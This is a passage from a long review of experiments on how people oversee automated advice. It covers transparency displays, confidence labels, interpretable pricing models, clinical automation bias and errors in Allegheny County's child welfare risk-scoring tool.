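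### Adding the system's confidence

If people check too little because the system is usually right, it might help to tell them when it is more likely to be wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this with 131 students and a Recommender that was right on 75% of missions. About half the students saw a confidence label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, as explained in training. All the students did 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high.

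Overall, students who saw the confidence labels were no more accurate than students who did not. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, students with the labels rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, took longer and reported more workload. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity) did not differ significantly between the two labels. The labels changed how readily they rejected advice from one mission to the next, and because the two labels were about equally common, these changes cancelled out.

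The researchers found no sign that the labels helped more with high transparency than with low. They had hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would send people to the detailed display to look for the mistake, which would have produced such a difference. Instead, the students seem to have treated the label as a reason to disagree.

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots a system that advised them about ice on the aircraft in flight. Pilots who saw its confidence in each case were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But when the system reported low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by disagreeing every time, and some pilots said they did this. If it had been right 60% of the time, always disagreeing would have produced more mistakes than following the advice.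 A low-confidence warning is therefore most useful when the system is wrong so often in those cases that the operator can reject its advice without further judgement. When its accuracy is between that extreme and good performance, the operator still has to work out which advice is wrong.

### Letting operators choose what to see

As another remedy, Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose whether to see detailed information. They reasoned that people would be more likely to study information they had asked for than information that was always displayed. In two experiments, students completed 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency and 50 in which they could choose the level. The Recommender was right 80% of the time.

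| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| When they chose | After a six-second preview, before seeing the advice | At any time during the mission |
| Missions on which they chose high transparency | 39% | 43% |
| Participants who never chose it | 16% | 24% |
| Participants who always chose it | 5% | 14% |

Asking for the extra information took no time and added little clutter to the screen, yet people declined it on more than half of the missions. In the first experiment, they asked for it more often when a mission looked difficult. They did not ask for it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them a larger part of their bonus.

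Letting operators choose when to see the detailed display made no difference to accuracy in either experiment, compared with always or never showing it. Having to choose increased their workload in the first experiment. One weakness of the idea is that the software can also go wrong on easy missions, and an operator who opens the detailed display only for hard ones will miss those errors.

Participants may also have needed more practice. In the second experiment, high transparency improved sensitivity and saved time for people who had it in the last block of missions, but it gave no advantage to those who had it in the first. All of the Western Australian experiments used novices and lasted about two or two and a half hours, so they may understate how much the same display could help a trained operator.

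### When the system explains itself in words

At least one military experiment did not find a benefit from showing operators this kind of information, even when the aid's advice was right. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, recruited 128 people online for a simplified naval task. Six other ships moved whenever the participant's ship moved. One was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed it at a constant distance. About a quarter of all moves were random, so a single move was weak evidence of a ship's intent. In the group's earlier experiments, people had correctly identified the hostile ship and its behaviour only about half the time.

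An automated aid highlighted the ship that was the most likely suspect, and half the participants also saw a printed explanation of the choice, based on the ship's recent movements. The aid made people faster and more accurate, but the explanation had limited effects on any aspect of performance. Patton and colleagues point out that printed explanations take attention away from the data and from learning the task, and that people may not read them.

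The statement was an explanation based on the same movements the participants had been watching, so it gave them little they could check the aid against. Giving reasons does not make trust easier to repair, either. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* reports an experiment in which people watched soldiers work with a robot that sometimes misread a situation. In some trials the robot shared the logic behind its decisions. People's trust in the robot depended on whether it had been reliable, regardless of how much of its logic they had seen.

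### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) tested transparency with licensed nuclear plant operators in three simulator experiments, summarised by van de Merwe and colleagues. The operators used either conventional displays or displays designed to make the automation's activities visible. The first two experiments concerned automation of individual plant components. In the third, an automated agent controlled the whole plant and carried out a cold start-up while the operators monitored it and intervened when necessary.

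| | Component automation | Plant-wide agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information added | Automatic activity shown next to the component concerned, detailed displays of controllers and programs, and spoken messages | Two separate displays with the agent's current step, alerts, planned actions and history |
| Response to faults | Faster | No benefit |
| Detection of abnormal plant conditions | Better | Worse |
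| Completion of the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better only when messages gave the cause of a failure | No difference |

The results for components are among the strongest in favour of transparency, because skilled people spotted problems better and found the work easier. Operators' situation awareness improved only when they were told both what had failed and why. That finding is a little uncertain because operators rated their own awareness on a questionnaire, which Van de Merwe and colleagues note may measure confidence instead. In a study of helicopter crews working with drones, the questionnaire showed no effect of transparency, but a test of what the crews knew about the situation showed an improvement.

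With the plant-wide agent, operators who had the extra displays noticed fewer abnormal conditions and checked the plant's own information less often. Perhaps they watched the agent instead of the plant. Operators without those displays had to work out what the agent was doing from temperatures, pressures and other plant readings, so they would have been watching the readings that reveal trouble. Similarly, in the vehicle experiments, people who had an account of the software's work checked less themselves.

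However, the level of automation may not explain the difference. The component displays put much of the new information beside the equipment it described, while the agent's displays were on separate screens, and the tasks also differed. An agent whose activities appeared on the main plant display might have produced better results, but these three experiments do not show whether it would. They are also indirect evidence on showing inputs and limits, since the displays mostly showed what the automation was doing and had done.

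### What the pooled studies found

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched 1,714 records published from 2000 to the start of 2021 and found 17 suitable experiments, nine of them military. They saw an overall trend towards better situation awareness and performance, especially when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it and could step in. Of the nine studies that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement and the rest found no effect. The benefit was less clear for people who only watched an automated vehicle or squad member and could not intervene.

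There is little evidence about professional settings. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without relevant expertise, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Apart from the nuclear operators, the only professionals were airline pilots, who checked software's suggestions for where to divert an aircraft. Two other studies used ordinary drivers.

Meta-analyses differ on whether transparency helps. Rajabiyazdi, in a meta-analysis of ten studies, could not conclude that it improves task performance on average. Patton and colleagues, citing a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) and two reviews, report that people and automation usually performed better together when people could see the automation's reasoning, particularly when they were responding to its suggestions.

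An average over all trials can hide what happens when the automation fails. A meta-analysis of experiments like those from Western Australia would correctly show an average improvement, even though the operators did not catch wrong advice more often.

### Does transparency add to the workload?

Most experiments have not found that giving people more information overloads them. In van de Merwe and colleagues' review, only two studies reported higher workload, and the others that reported a result found no change or a reduction. In one of the two, people looked longer at a display with added symbols. In the other, people had more text to read and rated the task as more physically demanding.

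The form of the display probably matters more than the amount of information in it. Gegoff and colleagues attribute their participants' lower workload and faster decisions to icons and graphs, where earlier researchers had mostly used text. Operators need less effort when a graph does part of the comparison for them. Participants in the simulated Mars landing had to interpret extra screens of satellite and storm data, and they reported more effort when the adviser was imperfect.

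Low workload is not always good news, though. If people feel less burdened because they have stopped checking, the questionnaire will record an improvement.

### How many studies showed inputs or limits alone

All 17 experiments in the review compared less transparency with more, adding information in layers. Eight used the SAT model, so they can't separate the effect of showing constraints from that of showing reasoning. Several of the others also combined different kinds of information. The interface in one driving study showed the conditions in which the automated mode was available, what the car had detected and the reason for each manoeuvre.

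Two papers on drones come closest to showing a system's limits. People supervised drones that could lose some of their abilities, and the added information described what each drone could still do. One message read "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path." A supervisor who sees this knows what has stopped working and what to do about it.

Participants with the capability information had better situation awareness and lower workload. The display also showed each aircraft's past, present or projected flight path, so even this study did not fully isolate the effect of showing limits. Unlike most of the other displays, the message made clear what the drone's supervisor had to do, which was to take over the altitude and the speed. The Western Australian participants had to work out from a missing symbol that the software had made a mistake, and then what difference the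 mistake made.

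## Apartment prices and a model with visible inputs

Most of the military experiments added several kinds of information to a display at once. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) changed much less in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They asked members of the public to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple pricing model, and showed only some of them how the model calculated its price. Those people followed the model's good predictions no more closely than the others did, and in three of the four experiments they were worse at correcting a large mistake.

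### The pricing task

Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, including floor area, number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and distance from the subway. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used all eight facts. The two versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment. For each version, some participants saw the weights and the others saw only the predicted price.

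All participants could see the input values. Even those who could not see the model's weights had to answer a question about how many of the facts the model used. The experiments tested whether showing the weights as well helps, and weights are closer to an explanation than to input transparency.

Participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. They then estimated the prices of twelve more. In the first two experiments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Another group did the task without a model.

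### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

The last two apartments were unusual. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers made up, had three.

A hypothetical example shows why a model might overprice apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Suppose buyers pay $250,000 for each bedroom and $50,000 for each bathroom, and nearly every apartment has as many bathrooms as bedrooms. A model that counts only bathrooms will learn a weight of $300,000 for each one, because a bathroom usually comes with a bedroom.

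| | Two bedrooms, two bathrooms | One bedroom, three bathrooms |
|---|---|---|
| What buyers pay | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Model's price | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| Error | None | $500,000 too high |

The real two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. The three-bathroom apartment had 726 square feet, so its price was:

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

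The model would have priced the same apartment at $816,000 with one bathroom. The eight-feature version did include bedrooms, but the researchers had given it the same bathroom weight to keep the two versions alike, and it made almost the same mistake.

To correct the price, participants had to notice that three bathrooms are strange in a one-bedroom apartment, although neither number is strange alone. They also had to realise that the model adds the full $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. The weights show this directly, so participants who saw them should have had an advantage.

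### Results of the four experiments

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Estimates for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price (p = .003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, nearer the US norm | Same result (p < .001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference (p = .847) |
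| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Same result as in experiment 1 without the warning (p < .001), no significant difference with it (p = .996) |

In experiments 1 and 2, people who saw two weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw none. But predicting the model better did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, those who saw two weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Participants with a model were more accurate than those without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its predicted price.

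People without a model priced the odd apartments more accurately than people with one. The two-bathroom apartment had sold for $649,000, but both versions of the model priced it at over $1 million. For this apartment, the evidence that seeing the weights made people's estimates worse is less consistent. Seeing them did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's price in either experiment, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also report that people who saw the weights made larger errors relative to the true price.

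Experiment 3 measured how far people moved towards the model after seeing its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates a price of $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between people who saw a model's two weights and people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden.

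In a pilot for this experiment, people who had seen the two weights gave first estimates closer to the model's prediction, even before they had seen that prediction. They had probably learned the weights from earlier apartments and begun to apply them. This finding is more worrying for oversight, because an operator who has adopted a model's rule is no longer a fully independent check on it.

### Was it information overload?

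The researchers offer two explanations, which could both be true. The extra numbers may have overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment itself, so they missed the odd combination of rooms. Participants may also have anchored on their guess of the model's price, which stayed on the screen while they gave their final estimate in the first two experiments. People who saw the two weights guessed that price well, so on the odd apartments the figure on their screen was much too high. People who could not see the weights tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses were lower and closer to a sensible price. In experiment 3, people saw their own first estimate instead, and the difference between the groups disappeared.

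Experiment 4 removed the guess and used only the two-feature model. People who saw the weights still did worse, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. For two apartments, each with three bathrooms and one bedroom, half the participants also saw a red message saying that the combination was unusual and asking them to take it into account. Their estimates deviated further from the model's price (p < .001 for both apartments), and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

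This fits the overload account but does not prove it. Two weights and a subtraction are not much information. Perhaps people saw that the arithmetic was correct and took that as a justification for the price. The message would have helped in that case too, because it told people to adjust their estimates and not only what to look at. The researchers used people's price estimates to infer what they had noticed.

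The experiment in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to measure attention more directly. Explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. People valued the explanations but accepted the AI's recommendations about as often as before. The result supports the idea that an explanation of the software's reasoning competes with the case for attention, but it doesn't show that people miss more errors as a result.

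### Showing every input or flagging an unusual one

An operator who is shown only the inputs has to compare the values with what is normal, whereas a flag reports a comparison the software has already made. The red message in experiment 4 gave participants no new data about the apartment, because the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms were already on the screen.

How useful a flag is depends on how the software defines "unusual". A simple check that each value lies within its normal range would not flag the three-bathroom apartment, because only the combination is odd. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect such cases. They had found the weakness themselves by looking at the model's weights and working out which apartments it would overprice. Someone with time to study a model may therefore benefit from seeing its workings, even if an operator judging one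 case after another does not.

Software can also have trouble detecting unusual inputs. *PolypSAM-Open* describes a model for finding growths in colonoscopy images that rated surgical instruments as more normal than the growths. Its score for telling the two apart was 0.43, where 0.5 is chance. It still drew neat outlines around the instruments, with nothing to suggest a mistake. The paper proposes measuring how far an image lies from the training data and raising an alert if the distance is too large. Clinicians seem to want something similar. In the interviews reported in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, most wanted to compare their patient with the population used to train the model.

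Some evidence supports directing people's effort towards unusual cases. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone, but the gap was generally smaller on cases unlike the AI's training data. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when images had atypical features or unrelated artefacts.

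But the model can still be right about an unusual case. In experiment 4, the message appeared only where the model's price was far too high, so the experiment cannot show how many good predictions people would spoil if the message appeared with those too.

### Recent tests of warnings

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested a stronger measure than a flag. They gave 259 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, several of these or none, and an AI rated the likelihood of each. For some clinicians, the software withheld suspect predictions and displayed "the model defers to you". These were the results for the suspect predictions:

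| | No AI | Suspect predictions shown | Suspect predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the unnecessary treatments that bad advice had caused, but clinicians still missed more conditions than they did without AI. They may have read the message as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have thought more readily of the conditions the AI gave a prediction for.

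A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much good advice clinicians would lose if the software often deferred unnecessarily, as a detector of unusual patients might.

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did measure responses to right and wrong advice separately. An AI judged whether a car's asking price was reasonable, and some of the 240 participants also saw what it had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Seeing these extra assessments raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = .040). The drop in rejection came from cases where the two assessments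 agreed, in which it fell from 37.5% to 25.0%, although the AI was no more accurate when they agreed than when they disagreed.

The researchers suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. That would avoid the false reassurance, but showing a conflict had no effect on people's decisions in this experiment. People would probably also need an explanation of what a conflict implies about the advice, and the display would be useful only in a system where conflicts predict errors.

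*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing the AI's confidence in each case brought people closer to the AI when it was right and made them rely on it less when it was wrong. The confidence labels in the Western Australian vehicle experiments had no such benefit.

General warnings don't identify which cases the operator should doubt. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, gave people image-classification advice that got worse as the experiment went on. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had better results. In three experiments with a medical setting, warnings reduced how far people adopted the AI's biases. A bias repeats from case to case, so a person may be able to guard against it without knowing which answers are wrong.

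### From lay participants to trained operators

Participants in the apartment experiments earned a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy, and they had seen at most ten practice apartments. An estate agent would presumably find a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment odd even without a red message. Scaling down the prices in experiment 2 made them more familiar, but the participants were still not experts. The researchers caution that other users, models and tasks might give different results.

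Medical studies suggest that expertise helps people resist wrong advice, but far from always. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI strongly affected inexperienced readers of brain scans. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans with false alarms as unremarkable both with and without the AI. The study had only nine readers, so this result may reflect these particular people as much as their experience.

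*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found no consistent pattern. Of the 11 that looked at how expertise affected clinicians' actions, four found that experts followed the AI less often than novices did, and seven found no clear relationship.

Experts can also rely too little on AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept their own correct answer in 85.6% of cases where the AI was wrong. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 10% of the time. A flag that makes people more sceptical would do little for such users, because they already reject most of the advice that could help them.

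Even attentive experts miss large errors. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had falsified. The experts detected 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. A professional might therefore catch an error as large as the one for the three-bathroom apartment more easily than a typical one, but detection would be far from certain.

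Operators who use the same model every day could in principle learn where it fails. The study's participants had no such chance, because they saw only twelve apartments and got no feedback. But practice may not be enough. According to *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

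## Child welfare scores computed from wrong data

The apartment-price model made errors from correct data, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault fed wrong data into a model that rates the risk to children. The people using it saw only the resulting scores. They still corrected for many of the wrong ones, probably because they could read the family's records and knew what the caller had said.

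### How the tool works

When somebody in the county reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener takes the details and looks up the family. Some allegations, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse, always lead to an investigation. For others, including neglect, truancy and drug use by parents, the county decides whether to investigate. These discretionary referrals made up 79% of the total in 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

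Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored the discretionary referrals. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's Department of Human Services, says the developers built the tool from nearly 77,000 past referrals and 800 kinds of data. It predicts whether a judge will order a child removed from home within two years. The department's website calls this the likelihood of harm, but a court may remove a child who would have been safe, or never hear about one who is in danger. The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because repeat reports can have causes other than serious abuse.

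According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the first version of the software used demographic details and child welfare, public welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health records for everyone connected with the referral. It converted its predictions to a scale from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the case.

Screeners saw the score but none of the inputs. If the predicted risk of removal scored 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory" label, so closing the case without an investigation needed a supervisor's approval. The county has since replaced the number with the words "high-risk protocol" for scores of 18 to 20 if the household includes a child under 16. Scores of 1 to 12 produce a "low-risk protocol" if every child is at least seven. The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. The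 investigator who then visits the family never sees the score.

### The fault

For some time after the launch, database queries wrongly returned zero for some of the model's inputs. The model might therefore score a family with several earlier referrals as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low and others too high.

De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score shown to the screener. They studied 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county had to investigate and those about families already under investigation. The "correct" score is what the model would have produced from the right data, so it could still be wrong about the child.

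| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score called for the mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score called for the mandatory label, after the tool | 71% |
| Screen showed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Screen showed the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Screen showed 11–15, correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Screen showed 11–15, all others | About 30% |

The tool did influence decisions. The county investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the tool's launch, but afterwards it investigated more of the high-scoring referrals and fewer of the low-scoring ones.

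Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. When the correct score called for the mandatory label, they investigated about as often whatever the screen showed, even if the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of families the software had mistakenly labelled mandatory, compared with more than 66% of those it had labelled correctly. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear sign of discounting scores that were too high. Not all investigations of mislabelled families were mistakes, since a family whose correct score was just below 18 might well need one.

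Investigators' findings suggest that the workers' corrections were sound. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and to 15% of the others. The investigators had not seen the score, so it could not have influenced them directly. But nobody visited the families whose cases the county closed, so these figures cannot show how many children the workers missed.

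The recalculated scores may slightly overstate how well the workers spotted risk. They were based on later records, in which some details, such as the person named as the perpetrator, might have changed. If an investigation revealed such a change and it raised the recalculated score, the workers would appear to have spotted the family's risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

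### Would showing the inputs have helped?

Unlike most participants in the experiments on advice, the workers had information that did not come through the software. They could open the administrative records, which were correct even when the model's copy was not, and they had the caller's account, which the model never received. Their case is good evidence for giving operators an independent source of information, but it does not test input transparency, because the screen showed no inputs.

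De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs could have either helped screeners or misled them. Suppose the screen had shown "earlier referrals: 0" for a family whose file listed six. A screener who had just read the file would have noticed the conflict, and a few such cases might have led somebody to the faulty query. As it was, workers could correct a decision without finding out that the software was broken. But a busy screener might have read the displayed inputs instead of the file, and then both the score and the screener's check of it would have relied on the incorrect zero.

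Experience probably mattered too, since the workers in the study had learned to judge referrals from the raw records before the tool existed. When other researchers visited the office about five years after the launch, four of the nine call screeners they met had never done the job without the tool. Nobody has shown that newer staff would catch as many wrong scores.

### What workers knew about the inputs

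Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, who made those visits, report in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022) on about 37 hours of observations and interviews with the nine screeners and four supervisors. Most of these staff knew very little about which data the tool used, and one screener asked the researchers to explain it. The county had published detailed documentation online but deliberately told its own staff little, because it feared they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted.

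The workers investigated for themselves. They bet on what a score would be, discussed surprising ones, and ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Their conclusions were often roughly right:

| What many workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More earlier referrals raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims raise the score | Largely correct |
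| More people in the report raise the score | True of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but more children lowered it |
| More contact with public services raises the score | True of some criminal justice and substance abuse records, but a record of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and the model had stopped using public welfare records in 2018 |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | The model had included broad categories of allegation since 2018 |

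These beliefs affected workers' decisions. They discounted a high score if it seemed to come from parents in a custody dispute who kept reporting each other. In one case they overrode the score because the tool had counted a father who was in prison and had no contact with the child. In another they investigated despite a low score because the caller had described a worrying visiting relative whom the tool had not counted. To make these decisions, workers had to know, or correctly guess, what the tool had counted.

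Workers wanted to know which people and facts had contributed most to a score, how much weight each had, and whether the tool drew on databases they couldn't see. One asked whether dead relatives counted. Some wanted to remove a fact and see how the score changed. But the county's fear of manipulation had some basis. One worker knew that the type of allegation mattered and was wary of entering too many in case they raised the score unfairly.

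Workers also had reasons to follow the tool that better information would not have removed. They had to justify in writing any decision to override a high-risk label, and managers reviewed how often they did so. Some workers said they had agreed with scores against their own judgement. If similar pressure existed in the first year, workers may have investigated some of the 57% despite doubting the label.

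Knowing a tool's limits can also give people an excuse to ignore it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match the score. Both criticisms may be fair, but they apply to almost every family, so they do not help anyone identify which scores are wrong.

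### Reminding people what a model cannot see

A more specific warning would list the facts the model lacks. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on house prices in Ames, Iowa, in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022). Their 664 participants saw eight facts about each house and a price predicted by a model that used only five of them. The model left out the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and the rating of the materials and finish. It was about 70% accurate, compared with 81% for a version that used all eight.

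Participants priced 12 houses with feedback and then 12 without. One group was told nothing about the missing facts. Another read a single notice about them at the start. The third also saw the missing facts highlighted in yellow beside every house, with a suggestion to take them into account.

| | No notice | One notice | Notice and reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much closer people came to the true price than the model did, on average | $17,466 | $15,560 | $20,226 |

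Neither kind of notice significantly improved accuracy overall. People in all three groups were more accurate than the model because they had learned from the feedback that bathrooms and materials mattered. This was not hard to learn, since the screen showed only eight facts.

The reminders did change how people reached their estimates. Participants with a lot of experience browsing for homes tended to disregard the model when they had no reminders, but combined its prediction with the missing facts when they did. One described a sensible method, which was to assume the prediction was for an average house and then adjust it up or down for the bathrooms and materials.

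The single notice made less experienced people slightly less accurate, though the effect was barely significant. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the notice lowered their trust in the model without helping them correct its scores. People who saw the reminders did not have this problem, perhaps because they knew exactly which facts to take into account.

Even a precise reminder that the model lacks a fact can mislead if that fact is related to the model's inputs. Heating type predicts a house's price fairly well on its own, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by less than one percentage point because the other inputs already conveyed most of the same information. Someone who adjusts the model's price for heating may therefore count that information twice. A call screener could make the same mistake if a caller describes a mother's drug use. The call is not an input to the model,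 but the score may already reflect her treatment records.

Holstein and colleagues suggest that reminders might help more in child welfare, where workers have hundreds of facts to consider and no quick feedback. But participants in their experiment received the missing facts as neat numbers and categories. A screener has to judge whether a caller is frightened, mistaken or vindictive, and the experiment does not show whether a reminder would improve that judgement.

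### Families with more records

Programmers could fix the false zeros, but a more lasting problem is that public databases contain more about some families than others. The county may have a record of a parent's addiction treatment at a public clinic, but it probably won't have one for a parent who gets the same treatment through private insurance. The model can then count the treatment against only the first family, even though the children in both families may be equally safe.

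Showing the inputs would not fully expose this bias. A zero for addiction treatment could mean that the parent never needed treatment or paid for it privately. During the fault, it could also mean that the query had failed. Screeners can't easily tell what is missing from a short record, though they can discount a long one if they think it is irrelevant.

Workers suspected such a bias, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an account by one of the researchers who interviewed them. They thought the tool gave too high a score to families with many past reports, criminal records or public medical records. The tool does not use race, but workers said Black families often have more of these records than white families.

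Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared the tool's scores with what workers actually did in discretionary referrals. They used scores recalculated without the fault, so the false zeros do not explain the differences:

| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
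| Investigated before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Investigated by workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Given a high score by the tool | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Given a mandatory label by the tool | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

If the county had investigated every child with a high score and no others, the racial gap would have been more than twice as wide as it was under the workers' decisions. Part of that difference could arise because the county would have investigated 58% of children, more than the workers did. But the gap is also wider for the mandatory label, which covers only 26% of children, so the number of investigations probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Most workers told the researchers that they were not trying to reduce racial disparities. They looked at why a family had a record and did not count the record itself against the parents.

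A narrower gap does not prove that the workers' decisions were more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues originally found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and workers using it for 46.5%. After the county supplied corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Predictions of removal are also hard to score fairly because an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal.

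### The critics and the county

Critics object to the data as well as the scores. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research arguing that the child welfare system watches some families too closely, and that tools like Allegheny's use the resulting data. It also notes the irony that the county introduced the tool to curb screeners' biases, but screeners ended up having to correct for biases in the tool.

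The county replies that the tool has reduced racial disparities. Its 2024 summary cites Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023), who compared decisions before and after the launch and allowed for changes in referrals that the tool did not affect. They found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children in the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the tool. The county also cites a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, in which the gap in investigations halved. The county regards many of the public's objections as unfounded, and notes that participants in one set of discussion groups who called the tools racist had not seen this evidence.

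The two sides mostly answer different questions. The county's evidence compares workers who have a tool with workers who don't, while Stapleton and colleagues compare workers with the tool acting alone. A tool could make screeners treat Black and white children with the same score more alike while still scoring families with long public records too high. A comparison of children with similar scores would show the improvement but not the bias in the scores.

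At the end of October 2026, Allegheny County DHS's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as part of the screening process. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article by an advocacy group opposed to such tools, reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination had been open since 2022 without public findings. It also describes a $6 million federal programme, announced in 2026, to help child welfare agencies try out predictive tools.

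In 2024, the county planned to train new screeners in how the tool works, give them feedback on their overrides and perhaps show separate scores for different outcomes. Its listed plans did not include showing screeners the data behind each family's score.

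## Biased diagnosis software and chest X-rays

Child welfare screeners caught many wrong scores because they had other information about the family. Hospital clinicians usually have even more information, including test results, an examination of the patient and the X-ray itself. In 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published a randomised trial testing whether clinicians could catch a deliberately biased diagnosis model if they saw which parts of an X-ray had most affected its predictions. The biased model made clinicians considerably less accurate, and showing them those parts of the X-ray helped only a little, if at all.

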